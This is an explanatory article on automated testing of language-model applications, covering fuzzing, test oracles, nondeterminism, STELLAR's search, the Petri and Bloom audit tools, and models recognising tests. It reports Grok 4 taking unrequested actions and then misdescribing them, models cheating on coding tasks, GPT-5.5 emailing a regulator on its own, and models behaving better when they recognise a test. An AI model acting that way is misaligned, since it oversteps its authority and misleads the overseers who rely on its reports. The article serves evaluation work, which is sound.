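# Stress-testing AI models with free-text outputs: coverage, failure and progress in automated testing

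## What changes when the tested system answers in free text

Automated stress-testing of a language model means using software to send it thousands of varied inputs and search the replies for bad ones. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and writes text back one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Testers usually examine a finished application built on such a model, and the *system under test* is that whole application, including the model and its instructions, tools and settings. A *campaign* is one run of an automated tester against one system under test with a fixed budget. People cannot write and mark enough tests by hand because the space of possible inputs is enormous, which *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) gives as the reason for automating the work.

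Much of the method comes from software engineering, where automated testers have found many serious faults. These testers rely on two signals that ordinary programs produce automatically but systems that answer in free text do not.

### How a fuzzer tests ordinary software

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed. Suppose the program opens image files. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tester first adds small counters that record which parts of the code run, and supplies a few valid images as a starting collection. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop, which Borgolte (2026), in *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?*, sets out roughly like this:

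1. Pick an image from the collection.
2. Mutate it, for instance by changing or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the mutated image.
4. If the program crashes, report the image as a finding.
5. If the program ran code that no earlier image had reached, add the image to the collection. Otherwise discard it.

"New code" here means a new *edge*, which is a jump from one block of program code to another, where each block runs straight through. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) explains that the popular fuzzer AFL++ saves an input whenever it detects a new edge.

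Keeping those inputs makes the loop powerful. Suppose faulty code sits behind three consecutive checks, and a random mutation passes any given check one time in a thousand. Blind mutation needs about a billion tries to pass all three at once. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success and starts the next round from it needs about three thousand, if later mutations seldom undo earlier ones.

So a crash counts as failure and reaching new code counts as progress, though reaching new code is only a rough guide to where the faults are. Borgolte gives the example of a loop that copies an input into a space with room for ten characters. Inputs of nine and eleven characters run the same code, but the longer one overwrites neighbouring memory and may let an attacker take over the program.

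### An assistant that tells patients how urgently to seek care

The program in the loop is now an invented assistant that reads a patient's message and replies with a paragraph of advice. It chooses among four levels of urgency: call an ambulance, be seen today, see a doctor within a few days, or manage at home. Clinicians call this sorting *triage*, and *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses on telephone lines do it with similar levels.

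A 58-year-old man writes that he has had pressure in his chest for forty minutes, it spreads into his left arm, and he is sweating. In a clearly bad answer, the assistant explains that indigestion, strained muscles and heart trouble can all cause chest pain, and advises him to book an appointment this week. Every medical statement in that answer is true, but the advice has him wait too long for care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of patients' questions about respiratory illness, makes the general point that a correct explanation can still be unsafe when it comes with the wrong timing of care. In a clearly good answer, the assistant tells the man that he may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance now, not drive himself.

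In the hard case, a 45-year-old woman has had burning when she urinates for two days and an ache on one side of her lower back since this morning. She has no fever and is eating normally. The assistant advises her to see a doctor within a few days, or sooner if she develops a fever or starts vomiting. Some clinicians would accept that advice, but others would want her seen today because the ache may mean that an infection has reached a kidney.

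Disagreement like this is common in medicine. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings varied more than those of language models in every scenario, with median standard deviations of 0.77 to 1.39 among physicians and 0.40 to 0.55 among models. Writing test cases carefully reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Janiszewski and colleagues used scenarios designed to have a single correct level of care, and the editors revised or discarded any on which two nurse editors disagreed. Five expert triage nurses still matched the reference answer only 94.4% of the time on the 50 public scenarios. In two older sets of cases, clinical experts judged that the descriptions had too little detail to determine an answer without asking the patient another question.

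### No crash and no new code

For all three of the assistant's answers, the server returns a paragraph and no error code. The ordinary software around the model can still crash or time out, but the bad advice about chest pain causes neither. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools, can also fail silently and deliver a wrong or unsafe result, whereas a traditional program throws an exception where it fails.

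Without a crash to signal failure, testers need a *test oracle*, which is whatever determines whether an output is a failure. It may be a clinician, a written rule, or a *judge*, meaning a second language model that marks the answers. *STELLAR* (2026), a testing framework for applications built on language models, defines the oracle as a function that returns 0 or 1 depending on whether an input reveals a failure.

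For the man with chest pain, the value is obvious to any clinician but hard for a simple program to compute. Comparing the reply with a stored correct answer does not work, because the assistant can phrase good advice in thousands of ways, and a reply can share nearly all its words with the stored answer and still differ in the few that matter ("today" instead of "this week"). Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such systems as a range of acceptable answers, rather than the single point it is in ordinary software. For the woman with back pain, the value itself is unclear. If three clinicians in five would call the answer wrong, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a 1, and a program cannot compute that decision. Software engineers call both difficulties the *test oracle problem*. It existed before language models, but people fuzzing for crashes could mostly ignore it.

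The loss of newly reached code as a sign of progress is easier to overlook. Language models are neural networks, which consist mainly of long sequences of multiplications and additions. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that a neural network's code does branch, but mostly according to the size of the network, so quite different inputs run the same lines. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single randomly chosen input reached 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested.

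This breaks step 5 of the fuzzing loop. The first patient message runs practically all of the model's code and no later message reaches anything new, so the fuzzer discards every mutation it makes and continues without guidance from coverage. SRLabs considers a typical campaign finished when the second half of its running time has brought no new coverage, and by that rule a fuzzer that measures coverage by a neural network's lines of code could stop after two tests.

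Counting every new reply as progress causes the opposite problem. Almost every reply differs from the last by a word or two, so the fuzzer would keep everything and have nothing to guide its search. Odena and Goodfellow make this argument about the numbers computed inside a network, which also differ for nearly every input. A useful measure of progress has to ignore trivial differences and detect important ones. Huo and colleagues find that no widely accepted standard of this kind exists for AI agents, and that developers rely on project-by-project judgments instead.

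### The same test, a different verdict

Fuzzing also depends on being able to replay a crash. This can be difficult even with ordinary programs, for instance when they depend on timers or random numbers, and SRLabs advises testers to find the unstable code and remove it if necessary. With a language model, randomness is normally part of how the system produces replies for users. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical replies.

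Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different replies to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual software.

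Such tiny differences change the model's choice of token only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model running alone with the same model in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. But a reply has many steps, and one changed token can change everything after it. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere between the two conditions.

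When a model's wording changes between runs of a clinical test, its verdict often changes too, but not always. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 models the same 45 patient cases ten times each, at the default temperature, and asked for one of three urgency levels. In 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high was right on some runs and wrong on others. For each case, gpt-4.5-preview was either right on all ten runs or wrong on all ten.

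A model can give the same wrong advice every time, so consistency alone does not protect the patient. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 scenarios ten times each on GPT-5.2 without giving it a triage guideline. It was right on every run for 28 scenarios, wrong on every run for 12, and right on some runs and wrong on others for the remaining 10. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that temperature settings close to 0 made a model's advice more repeatable, but *under-triage* (advising less urgent care than the case needs) persisted in cases with danger signs.

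The oracle's verdicts can also vary. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), the scores of the system under test had an average standard deviation of 0.192 for the same patient across ten runs, compared with 0.041 for the judge that marked it. Most of the variation in that study came from the system, but a tester has to measure both to know that.

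An unchanged verdict can also hide a changed answer. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that order tests and medicines in a simulated record system, running each task five times on identical inputs. With one small model at temperature 0.7, the pass-or-fail verdict changed in 21 of 50 tasks. The orders changed in all 43 tasks where the model placed any, and in 22 of those the benchmark recorded a fail every time. Both models in the study were small and compressed, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger ones. Marking answers only as pass or fail could hide such changes in any system.

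A test of such a system therefore has a probability of failing, and one run estimates that probability very badly. Suppose the assistant gives the man with chest pain bad advice three times in ten. One run misses the fault 70% of the time, and five runs still miss it 17% of the time. If a developer changes the instructions in a way that fixes nothing and reruns the test once, the test has a 70% chance of passing, which would make the change look like a repair. Anyone who reports that an input failed "at least once" also has to give the number of runs, because the chance of that for this input is 66% with three runs and 97% with ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against comparing such figures across studies for this reason.

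### Four quantities that do not move together

Campaign results tend to run together four things.

- **The number of failures found** is a count of failing tests. It grows with the budget.
- **The failure rate** is the share of tests that fail. It depends on which inputs the tester chose.
- **Coverage** is the share of some stated set of things that the tests have reached. For the assistant, the set might be twenty common complaints.
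- **The risk from failures not yet found** is the chance that a real patient's message will trigger a fault that no test has revealed. (A fuller measure would also weigh how much harm each fault does.)

Because the assistant is invented, we can know its faults in advance. Suppose it has three. It advises waiting when patients describe chest pressure as "heartburn", which affects 20 of every 10,000 real messages. It overlooks pregnancy, which affects 10 of every 10,000, and it ignores blood-thinning medicine when patients report a blow to the head, which affects 5. Four test campaigns against this unchanged assistant might go as follows.

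| Campaign | Tests | Failures found | Failure rate | Complaints covered | Faults revealed | Risk not yet found, per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 18 of 20 | pregnancy | 25 |
| Broad, four times as long | 2,000 | 16 | 0.8% | 20 of 20 | pregnancy, heartburn | 5 |
| Chest pain only | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1 of 20 | heartburn | 15 |
| Chest pain only, twice as long | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1 of 20 | heartburn | 15 |

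Extending the broad campaign raises the number of failures from 6 to 16 while the failure rate falls. The chest-pain campaign produces 25 times as many failures as the broad campaign and reduces coverage from 90% to 5%, yet it leaves less undiscovered risk because it happens to find the most common fault. The broad campaign also covered chest pain, but never in the words of a patient who blames heartburn. Doubling the chest-pain campaign doubles the failures and changes nothing else. The fault with blood thinners remains even at full coverage. None of the campaigns' failure rates matches the 0.35% that patients would encounter.

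Code coverage can also miss failures in ordinary software. Borgolte reports that modern fuzzers stop gaining code coverage after about 48 hours, but that a fuzzer that also tracked the data a program stores found 50 new vulnerabilities in seven projects. Other fuzzers had been testing most of those projects for years, and one of the vulnerabilities had been in the video player VLC since 2011.

The last column of the table matters most to anyone deciding whether to release the assistant, but outside an invented example, nobody can read it off the results. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that practitioners were asking what assurance a campaign gives when it exposes no bugs, and when it is safe to stop. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers 300 hours of fuzzing without a finding and concludes that it is unclear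 what anyone should believe about the vulnerabilities that remain. *STADS* (2018), however, proposes estimating the probability that the next generated test will show something new, called the *missing mass*. That probability concerns the tester's next input, so it matches the risk to patients only if the tester's messages resemble the ones patients send.

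## How automated testers generate varied inputs

Testers of language models vary what a message asks and how it is worded, usually by having a second language model write the messages. Fuzzers, which test conventional software, can change an image file at random because the program has to handle any file without crashing. But random changes to the bytes of a patient's message mostly produce gibberish, and an assistant's reply to gibberish is poor evidence of how it would advise a patient.

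### Drawing features at random

The simplest generator starts from a list of *features*, which are properties a message can have, each with a short list of possible values. For the triage assistant, the features might include the complaint, the patient's age, any regular medicine, the tone and the amount of misspelling. For each test, the tester draws one value for every feature, asks a language model to write a message with those properties, sends it to the assistant and passes the reply to the oracle.

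Each draw is independent of earlier results, so the failure rate is a fair estimate for the mix of messages that the list defines. However, this method can miss rare combinations. If a blow to the head is one of twenty complaints and blood thinners are one of ten medicines, one message in 200 combines them. A campaign of 500 tests would contain two or three such messages on average, and 8% of campaigns would contain none. If blood thinners aren't on the list, the combination appears only when the writing model happens to add them.

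Testing every combination of input features soon becomes impractical. *STELLAR*, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, used thirteen features to test an in-car assistant that recommends places to drivers. These gave 11,664,000 combinations, which would take almost two years to run at five seconds a test. Combinatorial methods and the safety tester ASTRAL spread a limited number of tests systematically over the combinations. Evolutionary search instead concentrates tests near inputs that have already produced poor results.

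### Breeding new tests from bad replies

Six of STELLAR's thirteen features concern content (venue, cuisine, rating, price, payment and parking). Four concern style, such as politeness and slang. The other three are perturbations, which delete words, add fillers like "hm", or replace words with homophones to imitate speech recognition errors.

The search works on numbers, so STELLAR encodes each feature as a number. If the values have a natural order, the number is the value's position in the list, counted from zero, divided by the length of the list. With possible ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a request for a rating of 4 becomes 1/4, or 0.25. If the values have no order, the number is just the position, such as 0 for a hospital, 1 for a bar and 2 for a restaurant. Separating the two types lets the search move a rating up or down a step without treating a bar as the midpoint between a hospital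 and a restaurant.

To run a test, STELLAR turns the numbers back into words and applies rules that remove senseless combinations, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. It then uses the values to prompt a language model to play a driver, sound human and use at most twelve words. The prompt also contains ten example requests, five written by hand and five retrieved from a database because they resemble the wanted features. The paper's example of a polite request with no perturbation is "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

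The assistant's reply then gets two scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. For the first score, a judge rates how relevant and direct the reply is and whether it offers a next step. The second score measures how well the best venue in the reply matches the request, point by point, with double weight on the type of venue. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

The replies in the table below are invented, but the scores follow those rules. The judge gives every reply 0.85, so only the second score varies. The database contains a place that fits each request.

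| Test | Request | Place offered | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Italian bar, rated 4, polite | Italian bar, rated 3.5 | 0.94 |
| Parent B | German restaurant, rated 5, slangy | German restaurant, rated 3.5 | 0.81 |
| Child | German bar, rated 5, slangy | Italian bar, rated 4.5 | 0.69 |

Parent A earns 2 points for the venue, 1 for the cuisine and 0.75 for a rating one step too low, which makes 3.75 out of 4. (The assistant has ignored the driver's stated rating and still passes easily.) From tests like these, the loop runs as follows:

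1. STELLAR compares tests drawn from a population of twenty and picks those with lower scores as parents.
2. In *crossover*, two parents exchange some of their features. The child in the table has A's venue and everything else from B.
3. In *mutation*, each feature has a 7% chance of changing. With thirteen features, that alters about one per test.
4. The language model writes the new requests, the assistant answers them, and STELLAR scores the replies and stores them all in an archive.
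5. The tests with the lowest scores survive into the next round. Among tests that rank equally, STELLAR prefers those whose scores differ from the rest.

The child has failed, so it is likely to become a parent in the next round, where a mutation might add a misheard word. STELLAR also discards any request too similar to an earlier one. When time runs out, it reports every failing test in the archive.

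The developers compared STELLAR's search with random testing on two navigation assistants and on six language models that they tried to provoke into unsafe answers. STELLAR found more failures every time. It found 2.5 times as many failures on average as existing methods, including random testing, and up to 4.3 times as many. With GPT-5-Chat, the strongest model they tested, 24% of navigation tests and 27% of safety tests failed. With the much smaller Mistral 7B, the figures were 39% and 80%.

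Finding more failures did not always mean finding a wider variety. When the developers grouped the failing safety inputs by similarity, random testing covered more of the groups than STELLAR on four of the six models, for example 92% against 82% on Mistral 7B. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, STELLAR was slightly ahead, at 98% against 96%. A test engineer with seven years' experience recognised most of the nine types of failure found in BMW's own assistant, but two had never come up in the company's testing. In one of them, the assistant told the driver to "apply the filter 'payment:card'", an instruction meant for software.

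Evolutionary search helps only when tests that nearly trigger a failure score lower than tests the model clearly passes. The triage assistant's fault with blood thinners and head injuries appears only when a message mentions both. Messages that mention just one get full marks, so the search is no more likely to breed from them than from any other passing test, and it does no better than random drawing. The judge's mistakes can also misdirect the search. On the navigation replies, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.71 against human ratings (F1 combines missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect judge gets 1). When the judge wrongly marks down a good reply, the search breeds from that test as readily as from a real failure.

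### Agents that hold a whole conversation

Some failures appear only after more than one message. A patient may not mention her pregnancy until her fourth message, or may argue until the assistant agrees that her chest pain can wait. To test for such failures, developers have a language model play the patient and adapt its messages to the assistant's replies.

The best-documented tool of this type is Petri, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. It passed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes an audit roughly like this:

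1. A person writes a *seed*, a short description of the situation to test. Petri comes with more than 170, including one about flattering a user who is in a manic episode.
2. A language model called the *auditor* invents the user, writes the instructions for the system under test, and sends the first message.
3. The system replies. If it calls a tool, for instance to look up a record, the auditor makes up the result.
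4. The conversation continues for up to 30 turns. If the system resists, the auditor can roll back to an earlier point and try another approach.
5. A judge reads the transcript and gives it a score from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, citing the messages that support each score.

The auditor invents the user, the instructions and the tools, so a standard audit tests a model inside an imaginary application. A hospital that wants to test its own assistant would have to put that assistant in the model's place.

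For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every model, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, then among the newest models, performed best and rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took unrequested actions and then misdescribed them when the simulated user asked about them. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

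Petri is for exploration, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model works out what a description such as "validates a user's delusions" covers. A model then invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out. Next, an agent plays the scenarios through, simulating the user and the tools, and finally a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A diversity setting controls how much the scenarios vary. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the first two stages produce the seeds and a scoring guide, and Petri's auditor and judge carry out the other two.

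Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Since nobody knows how often a model really behaves in these ways, they also instructed models to show ten odd traits and checked whether Bloom could detect them without seeing the instructions. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

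The result can depend heavily on which model plays the user. One quirk was a tone that grew more enthusiastic as the conversation went on. The altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about 6 when other models ran the same scenarios. Someone who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom where the judge must check objective correctness. Triage is partly such a case, because the judge may not know which symptoms need an ambulance, even if the agent plays a frightened patient convincingly.

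### When the input is at fault

An input is *valid* if a user could plausibly send it and the oracle's expected answer is still right for it. Suppose the woman with burning and back pain writes that she has no fever, and the expected advice is to see a doctor within a few days. If a perturbation deletes the word "no", she now reports a fever and should be seen today. An assistant that correctly tells her so gets a false failure, because the oracle records *over-triage*, meaning advice more urgent than the case needs. The oracle would pass an assistant that overlooked the fever and gave the old advice, even though that answer is dangerous.

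The writing model can cause the same problem by leaving something out. If STELLAR specifies a bar rated 4 but the written request omits the rating, the assistant loses points for missing a requirement it was never given. Two experts reviewed 50 of STELLAR's navigation requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. At that rate, about 65 of every 1,000 tests would be invalid. The search could raise that number because it builds new tests from low-scoring ones, whatever caused the low scores.

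Automatic checks can remove many invalid inputs before they reach the system under test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from 100 school mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer. A language model rewrote them in seven ways, at five levels each. Six of these ways were meant to leave the answer unchanged, and the seventh was meant to make the problem unanswerable, so the correct response was to say so.

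Every version in the first six groups had to keep the numbers that the answer depends on. For four groups, a language model also checked *entailment*, meaning whether the original problem follows from the new text. A judge looked for changes in meaning, or confirmed that added material was irrelevant, inessential or in conflict with the task. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Some of the 1,200 rejected versions may have been sound, since padded problems also had to reach a set length.

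Golsefid then labelled most tests by how much the text had actually changed, so a level 3 request that produced only a level 2 change counted as level 2. Golsefid counted a model as "collapsed" at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

| Change to the problem | Check, besides the numbers | Models that collapsed, with level |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Entailment and judge | None |
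| Misspellings and corrupted words | Entailment and judge | phi4-mini (2) |
| Layout only | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | Entailment and judge | gpt-4o-mini (1) |
| Inessential padding | Entailment, judge and length | gpt-4o-mini (3) |
| Conflicting instructions | Judge | gpt-4o-mini (2), phi4-mini (4), o4-mini (5), gemini-2.5-flash (5) |
| Question made unanswerable | Judge only; numbers could change | o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini (3), phi4-mini (5) |

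All four models are now old. The two stronger ones, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, handled everything except the last two rows. Accuracy over all the tests fell steeply at level 5; for o4-mini, it fell from 98% on the original problems to 65%. The five levels of unanswerable questions are different types of question and don't increase in degree. Level 5 is the type with an impossible premise, and much of the fall comes from it.

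The three larger models flagged these questions as impossible only 7 to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The small phi4-mini, the weakest on the original problems, flagged them 47% of the time. This may be a real weakness in the larger models, but faulty tests could also produce this pattern. If the checker wrongly passed a solvable question as impossible, a model that solved it correctly would count as failing. Golsefid acknowledges that language models did much of the checking and marking, and recommends comparing a sample with human judgments.

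### When the model recognises the test

A valid input can still look like a test, and a model that recognises it as one may behave differently than it would with real users. If a model misbehaves in 5% of situations of some type, but recognises 40% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a failure rate of 3%. The effect should be smaller for failures caused by missing knowledge, since extra caution can't supply a missing fact, such as a drug's danger in pregnancy. It matters most for failures that the model could avoid but wouldn't outside a test.

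Researchers measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested in two main ways. The first is to count how often the model remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test, which misses models that notice but don't say so. The second is to show the model a test transcript and a real one and ask which is more realistic. The share of comparisons in which it picks the test transcript is the *realism win rate*, and 50% would mean the model can't tell them apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound on recognition and the second as closer to an upper bound. For ordinary Petri audits, it reports win rates of 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

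Some clues that a model is being tested are avoidable, such as implausible users and tool results that contradict each other. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages, and edited the seeds by hand. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in Claude models' remarks about being tested. The edits also made opportunities for misbehaviour less prominent, and some models then missed them, so part of the fall in unrequested actions came from the change in the test. Other clues are part of the situation being tested. If a seed gives a model unusual power and conflicting goals, removing either would make it a different test.

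Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made coding tests more realistic by giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program code, which raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. Dish, an add-on to Petri, goes further by running the model inside the actual software that coders use, although the auditor still makes up most of the tool results, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' tests, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but left four other models at 3% or less.

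Ahlqvist and colleagues also let the model under test help write its own test. Before each turn, a copy of that model criticises the auditor's draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. Win rates rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5, but with some drift away from the seeds.

Three models showed more worrying behaviour in these more realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 showed less. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The realistic audits seldom created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits because it often complied when the harm was a small part of routine work, though it refused the harmful requests that the ordinary audits made openly. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate a model's failures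 as well as hide them.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with the evidence that the model recognised it was being tested. In the Petri 2.0 audits, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro remarked on being tested notably more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a newer model fails fewer tests and also recognises more of them, it may be failing fewer because it behaves better or because it recognises the tests.

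## Deciding whether a free-text answer is a failure

Once a valid message has produced a reply, an oracle has to decide whether the reply is a failure. Testers use six main kinds of oracle, often in combination. (Where nobody knows the correct answer, they can also use metamorphic relations, which compare a system's answers to related messages.)

| Oracle | What it takes in | What it returns | An answer it can misjudge |
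|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The reply and a stored correct answer | A score from 0 to 1 for shared words | Good advice in different words |
| Embedding similarity | The same two texts | A score for closeness of meaning | "Evidence of tumour", when the stored answer is "No evidence of tumour" |
| Rubric | The reply and a list of written criteria | A mark for each criterion | A reply whose fault no criterion covers |
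| Judge | The message, the reply and instructions, often with a rubric | A score or verdict, usually with a reason | A false report of something outside the text |
| Human raters | The same as a judge | One score or verdict per rater | A borderline reply that half of them accept |
| State check | The state the system should have produced and the state it did produce | A match or a list of differences | A sensible question asked before acting |

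### Comparing the reply with a stored answer

ROUGE-1, a common word-overlap score, doubles the number of words that two texts share and divides the result by their combined length. Suppose the stored answer for the man with chest pain is "This could be your heart, so call an ambulance now." The reply "This could be your heart, so call a doctor tomorrow" shares seven of its ten words with that answer and scores 0.7. The reply "Ring 999 immediately. These are signs of a heart attack" shares only the word "heart" and scores 0.1.

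The same problem occurs with real answers. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), pairs of correct reference answers to the same question averaged a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.28 with each other. The tested system's answers averaged 0.26 against those references, so a low score did not mean an answer was wrong.

Word overlap works better when the right answer has to contain particular words. *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above 0.85 between word overlap and human judgments on questions whose answers were mostly names. Those correlations compare whole systems, but a tester needs to judge individual answers, for which the correlations were generally lower. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human grades on 45 solutions, partly because the graders marked against the same reference solution that ROUGE used.

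Embedding similarity is meant to recognise paraphrases. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The score measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For medical answers in *From Small to Large* (2026), the average similarity to the correct answer was 0.695 for replies that a judge had marked correct and 0.284 for those marked incorrect.

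Embedding similarity has a serious weakness with negation that those averages hide. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic, which a sentence and its opposite share. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives the tumour example in the table and recommends fixed categories for such findings. Scores also depend on the embedding model. The three models in that study scored "CHF" against its full form, "Congestive heart failure", at 0.20, 0.27 and 0.74.

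### Marking the reply against criteria

A rubric replaces the stored answer with written requirements, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance". A person or a judge then decides whether the reply meets each one. This allows for different wordings, but it catches only the faults that the rubric's writers thought of.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge marked conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, half of which fell outside those criteria, including cart errors and mishandled allergies. The judge's written notes still described a problem with the cart or order confirmation in 114 conversations, but in 113 of them it recorded the problem under brand voice.

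In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the product's automatic gate reported none. The gate responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks. The developers had never connected the judge's scores to it, so those scores could not have affected the result.

Judge models also give inconsistent scores when they mark the same material again, as *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found. A new version of the judge can cause a larger shift. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such upgrade at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff investigated and concluded that the products had not become worse. Testers therefore have to record the judge's version and instructions along with the results.

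### Checking what the system did

Some failures cannot be detected from the reply alone. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) extended STELLAR's tests to assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. One driver asked a BMW prototype for several changes, complaining that the windows were open and the headlights were "blaring". The assistant listed the changes and ended with "headlights off—done!", but the headlights had not changed.

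The judge for this task is given only the driver's request and the assistant's reply. Under its rubric, a reply earns full marks for relevance if it addresses the whole request and confirms the change, and for clarity if it is clear and concise, so the false confirmation deserves a perfect score. A more capable judge would have the same problem, since nothing in the text shows that the headlights are still on.

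Sorokin and colleagues therefore added a state check. For each test, they specify the state the car should end up in, and a program compares it with the state the assistant produced. The program also checks for changes the driver did not request.

A state check can also count a reasonable answer as a failure. Another driver asked the assistant to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and it replied by asking whether to set the cabin to 25°C. Sorokin and colleagues count this as an unnecessary question. But the driver had asked for a drop *of* 25 degrees, so checking may have been sensible, and a program that looks only for the target temperature cannot take that into account. State checks also need a state to inspect. Unless the triage assistant can do something besides give advice, such as book an appointment, testers have to judge its words.

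### Turning a score into pass or fail

Judges often return a graded score, which is useful for guiding a search, but calculating a failure rate requires a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. The extended version of STELLAR keeps the cutoff of 0.75 for both the text score and the content score. For car control, the content score comes from the state check. Sorokin and colleagues chose 0.75 because it is halfway between a perfect 1 and a borderline 0.5.

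The effect of that number depends on how the score is built. For the navigation assistants, relevance counts for 55% of the text score, directness for 30% and offering a next step for 15%. Sorokin and colleagues derived these weights from people's overall verdicts and checked them with BMW experts. If the three grades for each quality count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a relevant and concise reply that offers no next step scores 0.85 and passes. A relevant but very wordy reply that does offer one scores 0.70 and fails, so a "failure" in those results can be a correct answer that was too long.

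For car control, relevance and clarity count equally. In one example from the judge's instructions, a user asks for the headlights and the sunroof, and the assistant says only that it turned on the lights. The reply gets half marks for relevance and full marks for clarity, for a score of 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 fail, so the reply passes the text check and the state check has to catch the omission.

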